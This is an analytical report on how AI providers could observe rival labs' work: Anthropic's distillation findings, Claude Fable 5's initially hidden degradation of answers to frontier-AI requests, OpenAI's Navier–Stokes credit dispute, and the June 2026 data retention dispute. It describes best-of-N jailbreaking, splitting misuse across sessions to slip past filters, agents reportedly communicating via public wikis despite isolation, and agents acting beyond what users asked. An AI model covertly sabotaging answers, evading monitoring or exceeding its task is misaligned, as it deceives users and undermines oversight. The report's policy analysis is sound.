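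Similarly, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's claims remain allegations, as Fortune (2026) described them, though none of the three labs appears to have publicly denied them. Outsiders can't easily check them because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the logs. Anthropic also had a reason to make the findings sound serious, because it argues in the same post that they strengthen the case for US limits on chip exports, which it already supported. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are probably about right, since Anthropic could count them in its own records, but deciding which accounts belonged to which lab took more judgement. Its claim that the Chinese labs' progress depends significantly on American models is much harder to establish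 from those records.

Anthropic used what it saw to build tools for detecting similar campaigns, tighten its checks on new accounts, and support a policy argument. It also shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities. These uses were for security or politics, and none of them shows that Anthropic copied a method from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. However, they do show that information about a lab's activity can spread well beyond the provider once the provider decides that the lab broke the rules.

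The labs were hiding, and Anthropic was looking for them. A researcher at a rival lab who asks Claude about a bug would attract much less attention. But if Anthropic did look, a researcher using a company account would be far easier to identify than someone behind a proxy.

### What metadata, patterns and text give away

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the account, IP address, payment method, time, and model used. It mainly shows who is using Claude and how much. If 40 engineers at a rival lab start using Claude in the same week, Anthropic could guess, without reading any prompts, that the lab has formed a new team or approved a new tool. If the accounts include names, public profiles may show what those engineers specialise in.

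Comparing many requests can reveal patterns. Suppose a rival normally sends 20,000 requests a day, mostly during office hours. One week it starts sending 200,000 a day, at an even rate day and night and all about the same length. A script is probably producing training data or running an evaluation. If the surge suddenly ends, the lab may have what it needs and be moving to the next stage. These would be guesses, because a new customer-support product could produce the same traffic.

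Anthropic used shared patterns to connect accounts that looked separate. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Repetition can also reveal the purpose of a request. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such prompt is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

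The text of the prompts reveals the most about the research. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which let it use Claude as a reward model. A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning so that training can favour the better ones. Someone reading these prompts could learn which training method DeepSeek was using and, from the scoring guides, what it counted as a good answer. The politically sensitive prompts suggested to Anthropic that DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

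A zero data retention agreement covers the text of prompts and answers, but the provider still needs to track usage for billing and may keep account and security records. A lab that negotiates such an agreement with a rival therefore gets more protection for its methods than for its schedule.

### Claude Fable 5 and the detection of AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic. One flagged requests involving frontier AI development. The model's system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures, revealed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with these requests without telling the user.

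Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it. The passage's examples of targeted work were building pipelines for a model's main training run, building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the prompt before the model processed it, nudging the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

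Users could see Fable 5's limits on hacking and biology. The hidden limit provoked a backlash within hours, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the limit "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose the visible filters and objected mainly to the hidden one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

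Anthropic quickly apologised and made the safeguard visible. In its apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms.

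In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives a safety reason for limiting this work: it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. But it also calls the first version of these limits "competitive use safeguards" and points out that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms. Safety and competition probably both played a part, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

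The critics worried mostly about hidden sabotage, which is a serious problem. If a researcher trusts a deliberately weakened answer, the provider can slow a rival's project as well as observe it. For a lab concerned about its secrets, the classifier is at least as important as the weakened answer. Anthropic was confident enough in its ability to recognise frontier AI development to build that ability into a public product.

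A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day and a classifier flags 0.03% of them:

100,000,000 × 0.0003 = 30,000 flagged requests a day.

At one minute each, they would take 500 hours to read, or one working day for about 60 people. That would be expensive but possible, and an AI model could summarise them much faster. Without the classifier, readers would have over 3,000 times as much text to read, nearly all of it irrelevant.

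Identifying requests about AI research is easier than telling which ones contain a discovery. A classifier might flag a student's coursework on distributed training along with a rival's best unpublished method. It might also miss a researcher who reduces the problem to a short algebra question. Someone with the right expertise would have to decide which flagged requests contained anything new.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic has a limited view of its customers' work. In the system card, Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might undermine research at another AI developer, and rates its monitoring as only a weak protection. It says it can monitor use at other organisations much less than use inside Anthropic, and partly relies on those organisations to notice trouble. The two statements are compatible, because recognising that a request is about chip design is easier than noticing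 subtle sabotage over a long project. But the admission makes it less likely that Anthropic was routinely following its rivals' projects from start to finish.

Now that the safeguard is visible, a rival lab's staff can tell when Anthropic's classifier has flagged their work, but Anthropic has already received the full request by the time the notice appears. Fable 5 also came with a data-retention rule that caused a separate dispute. The only use Anthropic has described for the classifier is limiting Claude's help, and no public evidence shows its researchers going through the flagged requests for ideas.

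## The Navier–Stokes dispute between OpenAI and users of its coding agent

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent most of the previous year on closely related problems and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from those drafts. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at the drafts, but conceded that it could not rule out an indirect effect through training.

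Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. The pair also used Claude, so Anthropic received some of the work.

A rumour about the pair's progress clearly helped start OpenAI's effort. There is no public evidence that their drafts contributed to the proof, but OpenAI has not shown that they didn't.

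### The mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's model proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result.

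Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved something similar for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations blow up by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular for the prize problem. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

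### From breakthrough to publication

Most of these dates come from Buckmaster's public statement and from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the two accounts largely agree on them.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
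| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets the new model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
| 5 September | | AI agents find the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
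| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI staff | Finishes checking the proof in Lean |
| 7 September | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

Buckmaster's email contained no mathematics. He said that the rumours probably referred to him and Alpöge, that the work was not Anthropic's, and that they would post it soon. Still, anyone who looked up his research could have guessed that the work concerned fluids.

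Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him on the calls that the model had received only the problem statement. He says he then learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, that the model had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt they showed him. OpenAI's published account also describes the easier problems and a good deal of human guidance.

The two sides also disagreed about credit. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted to leave Alpöge off a proposed paper and complained that Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority.

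### Buckmaster's suspicions and OpenAI's reply

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force. "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it," he wrote, and he doubted that a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI staff eventually agreed that they had sent the first prompt after information about his work reached the company. He also asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. The staff told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and says he got no answer.

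OpenAI says a rumour and the new model's unusually strong performance prompted the effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly.

The choice of a forced flow is less surprising than Buckmaster suggests, because the official prize problem allows four kinds of answer, two of which involve a smooth force. OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they might have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. They could therefore have reached the forced version from public sources, and probably the general method too.

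OpenAI's claim that the proofs differ is strongest for the Euler equations. Its agents proved that solutions can blow up with no outside force, which is harder because the mathematician can't choose a force that helps cause the blow-up. Buckmaster had mentioned this result only as something further work might reach, so the pair had no proof of it for OpenAI to copy.

The Navier–Stokes proof is more awkward for OpenAI. It used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Both methods draw on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which could explain the similarity, but the first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite them. The mathematician Riehl (2026) compared archived copies and noticed that OpenAI had replaced that version later the same day with one that was a page longer.

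OpenAI then answered the question about training that Buckmaster says its staff had left open. It wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it considered this unlikely.

Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything," and said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether it had used the pair's data. He has called for an independent investigation.

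An investigator would have to consider separately whether OpenAI's staff read the drafts, whether its agents retrieved them, whether a model was trained on them, and how much the company learned from rumours. A convincing answer to one could leave the others open.

### Staff reading the drafts

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. Bubeck said that OpenAI had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs, and no public information contradicts either statement.

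However, people do read some users' conversations. A few days after the announcement, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* on leaked documents about a programme in which people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Project Lily* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors for this and that they sometimes see whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal data first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through.

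These contractors check for problems such as flattery. One could in principle have seen part of a proof, but would probably not have recognised its importance or passed it to the mathematics team. No public evidence connects the programme to the pair's sessions.

To check whether staff read the drafts, an auditor would need OpenAI's access records for both mathematicians' accounts over the whole project. Those records might not be enough, because an employee could search many users' conversations for a phrase such as "smooth forcing" without looking up either person. The auditor would therefore also need the search records and the research team's internal messages from the first week of September. OpenAI's assurance that it accessed "no specific user data" might not cover a summary of what many unnamed users had been working on.

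### Agents retrieving the drafts

OpenAI's agents could run code and read stored web pages. If their computing environment had been connected to saved Codex sessions, an agent looking for useful material might have found the drafts without a person telling it to.

OpenAI says this did not happen and that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. But isolation can fail. Four days before the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison posted about OpenAI agents caught communicating through public wikis.

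This is probably the easiest possibility to check. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Nobody could read all of that, but at roughly four bytes per token it comes to:

130 billion × 4 bytes = 520 gigabytes.

That would fit on an ordinary disk, and a computer could search it in hours. An auditor could search the agents' messages, and the files and web pages they opened, for unusual notation and names of intermediate results from the pair's drafts. The auditor would also need a list of every data store the agents could reach. If the records were complete and the search found nothing, that would be strong evidence that the agents had not used the drafts directly.

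### Training on de-identified drafts

OpenAI excludes business accounts from training by default, so whether it could train on the drafts depends first on whether they came from personal or business accounts. Live Science reported that it was unclear which type Buckmaster had. He says he paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, including a large bill to OpenAI, but this doesn't establish which terms applied. Neither his training settings nor Alpöge's appear to be public.

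If OpenAI had known that all of the pair's work was in excluded accounts, it could have said so. Its concession probably means either that some of the work was available for training or that OpenAI did not yet know whether any of it was.

Judging by the dates, some drafts are more likely than others to have entered the training data. OpenAI began training its new model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough. To include the breakthrough from the start, it would have had to collect, filter and de-identify those sessions in that time. It could also have added them later, because training continued during the Navier–Stokes effort and the agents switched to a newer version of the model partway through. That would still have been quick. Drafts from earlier in the year had more time to enter the data, possibly through an older model, but Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of that period.

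It is also unclear how OpenAI uses its users' data. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what AI labs mean when they say that a user's data helps to "improve model performance". The phrase could cover several uses, some of which would pass on much more of a user's idea than others.

A model trained on the drafts might learn to predict their text. The evidence on memorisation suggests that a single pasted file would leave little trace. But during a research project, a coding agent may send the same files many times over several months, with small changes, so the central argument could appear in the training data far more often than one pasted program would. Removing duplicates would reduce this effect.

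A provider could instead use the sessions to create practice problems. It might take a statement the mathematicians were trying to prove, have a model attempt it thousands of times, and use Lean to reward successful attempts. The model could then learn a method that works without seeing any of the mathematicians' own proof. Even the choice of problem would be valuable if few other people were working on it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with the pair's sessions.

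Someone at OpenAI once assured Willison that the company works hard to stop its models from repeating users' text, but didn't explain how. Preventing repetition protects passwords and passages of code, but it does much less to protect a proof strategy.

De-identification would leave the strategy intact and may also make an audit harder. Once OpenAI has removed the account details, it may have no simple way to tell which training examples came from the pair. An auditor could search the training data for passages from their drafts but might miss a summary or a practice problem based on them.

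A proper check would require the pair's account settings on each date, a list of the data used to train each version of the model, and a precise description of how OpenAI turns usage into training data. If the drafts were in that data, the auditor would have to work out whether they had made any difference. The most direct test would be to train another frontier model without them and see whether it could still find the proof, but this would be extremely expensive, and the second model might still succeed or fail by luck.

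In a cheaper test, the auditor would ask the model to supply missing steps from the pair's unpublished drafts, along with equally difficult steps from mathematicians who had never used OpenAI's products. If the model did about equally well on both, general ability would be enough to explain the results. If it did much better on the pair's drafts, that would suggest that training on them had helped, though choosing steps of equal difficulty would take considerable judgement.

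### A similar complaint from Dresden

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had already put similar questions to OpenAI. On 1 August, the company announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, including one about non-sofic groups, which are algebraic structures that rearrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related mathematics with ChatGPT.

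Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether these conversations had entered the training data or whether the model could reach them while it worked. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he received a one-line reply saying "that did not happen". After OpenAI made its more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom argued that the reply could only have addressed direct access and called the reply dishonest. heise online (2026) reported his complaint on 10 September.

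Thom opted out of model training on 29 June. His earlier conversations may have been available to OpenAI, which makes an effect through training somewhat more plausible in his case than in Buckmaster's. Opting out applies to new conversations and doesn't remove old ones from a model already trained on them.

Thom was also surprised that Astra followed the approach he had developed with the mathematician Gábor Kun, because most researchers thought a different one was more promising. But he and Kun had published their approach. OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on their earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* points out that a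 model that searches widely enough may also succeed with an unpopular method. Thom does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations. He wants the company to explain the basis for its denial, including which data it used and what it checked.

### The rumour

There is much better evidence that the rumour influenced OpenAI, because the company's own account of the effort begins with the rumour. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

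The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize problem was wrong, although they believed they had a result for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. The rumour was still useful because it suggested that current AI models might be able to solve such problems.

That kind of information can change what is worth attempting. Willison calculated that all the tokens OpenAI's agents produced would have cost $15 million at public prices for Astra. The Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million. Suppose a lab thought that success would be worth $50 million to it in publicity and evidence of progress. The attempt would then be worth making if its chance of success were above:

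6.5 / 50 = 13%.

A lab that put its chance of success at 2% would not attempt the problem, but it would if a credible rumour raised that estimate to 20%, even if it had learned nothing about the method.

Willison compares this to computer security, where someone who hears that a program has an unfixed flaw can now set AI agents to look for it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, similarly warned that in his field "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can trigger an enormous AI effort before the original researchers have finished, and that this may discourage them from sharing promising ideas.

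It is less clear how much OpenAI heard. Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about the pair's progress to the company. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved a famous problem, it learned little about their work, but if it also heard that they were using a smooth force, it learned part of their method. OpenAI's decision to try every open Millennium Prize problem suggests that it had heard a vague rumour, because a team that knew the problem and the method would have had less reason to try the others.

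OpenAI later moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. It says it did so because the agents had solved the Euler problem, which took about 50 hours. If the Euler work started with the rest of the effort, the move came on about 3 or 4 September, and Buckmaster's email arrived on the 3rd. The Euler result was reason enough for the move, but an auditor should still compare when OpenAI made the decision with when someone there read the email.

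The prompts would help settle what OpenAI knew. If those from the first few days mentioned the Madrid method before any agent had found it, the auditor could ask who suggested it and why. OpenAI says it offered the pair access to all of its prompts, but Buckmaster describes seeing only one. OpenAI could easily publish the full set with reliable timestamps. That could rule out some of the more serious suspicions, though it would not show what staff said to each other in person.

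### Calls for an audit

The dispute quickly drew in other mathematicians. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September that criticised AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification and proper credit. An anonymous Belgian researcher complained in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI had listed only itself as the author of the proof. Readers therefore could not tell which ideas came from its staff and which from its agents.

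An audit could clear up much of this, but OpenAI alone has most of the records. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that outsiders still have little ability to trace where a closed model's discoveries came from, even when they can verify that the discoveries are correct. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but it doesn't show where the model got the idea for a step.

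As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent investigation of the dispute. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes secure on-site access and discussions with employees, both of which an investigator would need. These assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not the origin of the Navier–Stokes proof, but they suggest that OpenAI could arrange an independent investigation of the proof if it wanted to.

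### How far the case applies to a lab's secrets

The case shows that a rival's employee can put valuable unpublished work into OpenAI's tools, and that OpenAI may later be unable to say with certainty what happened to it. The drafts were about fluid mechanics, and their authors intended to publish them. The work was not Anthropic's research and, as far as is known, contained none of its secrets, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI obtained an algorithmic insight from a rival lab.

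A business account would make training on a lab's drafts less likely, but the lab would find it harder than Buckmaster did to notice a leak. Buckmaster could compare his work with OpenAI's because both sides published. If a rival learned a better way to train models, it would probably keep the method secret and release only a better model, so the lab that had the idea first might never suspect a leak.

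The rumour is more directly relevant to frontier labs. OpenAI heard that Anthropic's models had achieved something remarkable and committed millions of dollars of computing power to matching it. In effect, it responded to a false report of a rival's evaluation results. A true report about an unreleased model could prompt the same response, and it could spread through a conversation between friends without anyone entering it into a chatbot. Restrictions on outside AI tools, which some companies adopted later in September, would not prevent such a leak.

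Rumours about training methods could be useful too. A rival that hears "they have found a way to halve the cost of training" learns that the goal is achievable, and if it also hears "they did it by changing the number format", it knows where to look. AI agents can then try many variations and measure which ones work. This is harder than checking a proof, because testing a training method at full scale can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But a rival frontier lab can run many such tests, so the lab that made the discovery may need to hide its existence as well as its details.

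## The dispute over 30-day data retention for the strongest models

A lab that wants to keep its ideas from an AI provider can try to negotiate zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models and began keeping all customer inputs to those models for 30 days, even for customers who already had ZDR agreements. Its stated reason was that some attacks only show up when software can compare many requests.

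Many customers objected to the 30-day retention. OpenAI previewed a system that it said would catch such attacks without giving its staff access to the text, and Anthropic soon announced something similar. Both companies now offer eligible customers a version that keeps the record in the customer's own cloud storage, which makes it much harder for a provider's staff to read old prompts. But the provider's computers still have to process each prompt to answer it, and customers can verify only part of what happens on those computers.

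### The June rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and applies to the company's "Mythos-class" models. Claude Mythos 5 is open only to approved partners. Fable 5 is generally available and uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Businesses on standard terms also saw no change.

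The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had taken the most trouble to protect their data. It overrode their earlier agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. They could keep ZDR for older Claude models but had to turn retention on in at least one workspace to use Fable 5.

The retention requirement also applied to customers who bought Claude through a cloud company. When Amazon launched Fable 5 on Bedrock, its service for AI models, it warned customers that retained data would leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic now says that data from Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud.

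By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags text as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep it longer. It can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

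Anthropic also promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, according to the June notice that lebovic shared on the forum Hacker News in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. A rival lab might wonder what uses that promise rules out, because Anthropic treats distillation by competitors as a security threat and could count investigating it as safety work.

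The exception for flagged content is the most worrying part for a frontier lab. Suppose 200 researchers each run 20 coding-agent sessions a day, which makes 4,000 sessions. At any time, Anthropic would hold about:

4,000 × 30 = 120,000 sessions.

If its classifiers flagged one session in a thousand and it kept those for the full two years, it would eventually also hold:

4 × 730 = 2,920 flagged sessions.

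That is a small share of the lab's work, but it would probably include many of its safety evaluations, since these can look like misuse.

### The case for comparing requests

Anthropic's simplest example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request until one version gets through. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time whatever the wording. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is:

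1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

When one person sends 300 slightly odd questions that all ask the same thing, a filter that checks each prompt separately may reasonably let any of them through. Software that can compare the prompts will detect the repetition.

An attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI's Aleah Houze described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). A system administrator might ask either question. Larger operations can be spread over many sessions and accounts. In September, Anthropic described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to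 catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Some of this monitoring would protect the customer. If someone steals a company's access key for Claude, each request may look normal, and the sign of trouble is a change in the account's behaviour. Comparing requests can also reveal an agent that has started doing things its user never asked for, such as exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

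The provider may not need to keep the full text. It could keep only a label for each request, such as "asks about a software flaw", and look for suspicious combinations. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that any system has to store something to detect behaviour over time. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much original text they need besides such signals, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep only the alert.

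A provider that keeps the full text can recheck last week's prompts after discovering a new kind of attack. Labels don't allow this because they record only what the classifier checked for at the time. A person can also use the text to distinguish an attack from a security exercise. The attack on 50 organisations is good evidence that misuse can span sessions, but it doesn't show how many such attacks a provider would miss if it kept only labels.

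Anthropic probably believed its own argument. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but predicted the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI had a commercial reason to say Anthropic was wrong, but it also accepted that checking requests one at a time misses some serious risks.

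### The critics and what they sell

An adviser quoted in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, a relationship that gives him little reason to exaggerate. But his claim that the industry "totally rejected" the rule is too strong, because the original notice, copied in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, included support from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe.

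Some organisations refused to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Frontier labs have a similar problem with evaluations, because a test is less useful once the developer of the tested model has a copy, even if the developer promises not to train on it.

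Microsoft reportedly told staff to avoid Fable 5 in its internal tools, although it sells the model to customers through its Foundry service. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned companies that they could lose their intellectual property by relying on frontier labs' models. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," Nadella said, once with money and again with the knowledge a company must reveal to get useful answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they don't train on business customers' data.

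In September, Nvidia, Palantir and the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of outside AI services. The Navier–Stokes dispute had begun early that month, so the retention rule was probably not their only concern.

Most of these critics had a commercial interest in the dispute. Microsoft offers its own AI assistants and models, and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Palantir's software sits between an organisation's data and the AI models the organisation uses, so customers who distrust the model companies have more reason to buy it. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run AI themselves, and publishes models that run on those chips. Booz Allen sells AI services but competes less directly with Anthropic, and it has government clients whose information it must protect.

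The critics may still be right. Their restrictions on their own staff are better evidence of real concern than their speeches, because a company that gives up a strong coding model loses some productivity. But neither the restrictions nor the speeches are evidence that a provider misused anyone's prompts.

OpenAI had the most direct commercial interest. On 19 August, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for detecting misuse across requests. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and said it had developed them with more than 100 customers. That work must have taken some time, so OpenAI's post probably didn't cause the change, though it may have affected the timing.

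### One debugging session under each design

A researcher at a frontier lab might have a training run that becomes unstable whenever it moves to a new kind of data, and an unpublished fix that works for small models but not for the large one. If the researcher asks a rival's coding agent why the fix fails, the agent sends the training script, the settings and a log of the model's errors to the rival's computers. Those computers then hold the idea, the evidence that it works at a small scale, and evidence that the large run is in trouble.

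Fable's classifier for frontier AI development might block this request. If it didn't, the lab's exposure would depend on which of these designs applied.

| Design | Where stored content sits | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | With the provider or its cloud partner, usually for 30 days | Normally the provider | Classifier results, and the text during some reviews |
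| ZDR | Nowhere after processing, with some exceptions | No one, since there is normally nothing to unlock | Results of real-time checks |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges in the customer's storage for 30 days | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone is not enough | The category and severity of an alert |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage | The customer, if it turns this option on | The customer's report on a flagged case |

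### Ordinary logs and zero data retention

Under its ordinary API terms, OpenAI keeps the researcher's request in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Some features keep separate copies. The Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for programs, stores answers for at least 30 days by default, and a saved conversation stays until someone deletes it. OpenAI holds the encryption keys, so it can decrypt the text for review.

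Anthropic's 30-day rule works in much the same way, but eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of staff access. With customer-managed keys, the provider's systems generally need the customer's permission to unlock stored text, but its software can read the text until the customer withdraws that permission. The researcher's session would probably go unread because debugging doesn't look like an attack, but a thief who broke into the stored sessions could get a month of the lab's work.

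Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider normally doesn't keep the text after the researcher gets an answer. Classifiers still check the request as it arrives, and the provider can act on what they find. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. If a request runs in the background, the answer stays on disk for about ten minutes. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

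The excluded features matter more to a lab. OpenAI's ZDR doesn't cover its tools for uploading files, processing requests in bulk, fine-tuning (training a model further on the customer's own examples) or running evaluations. ZDR would cover the researcher's debugging question, but if a colleague used the evaluation tool to grade 5,000 answers from an unreleased model, OpenAI could keep them until someone deleted them, even with ZDR turned on for the whole organisation. A lab would have to block those features or make sure staff know that ZDR doesn't cover them.

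An agent can also pass data to other companies' services, whose own retention rules then apply. If the researcher's agent uses an outside search tool, the search company may keep the query even if OpenAI applies ZDR.

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice in advance. Under one fallback, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI can store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's terms therefore allow something fairly close to the Anthropic rule it criticised, though only for specific customers.

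### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing adds a memory to zero data retention, kept in the customer's storage. OpenAI began rolling it out to API customers on 22 September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's setup instructions.

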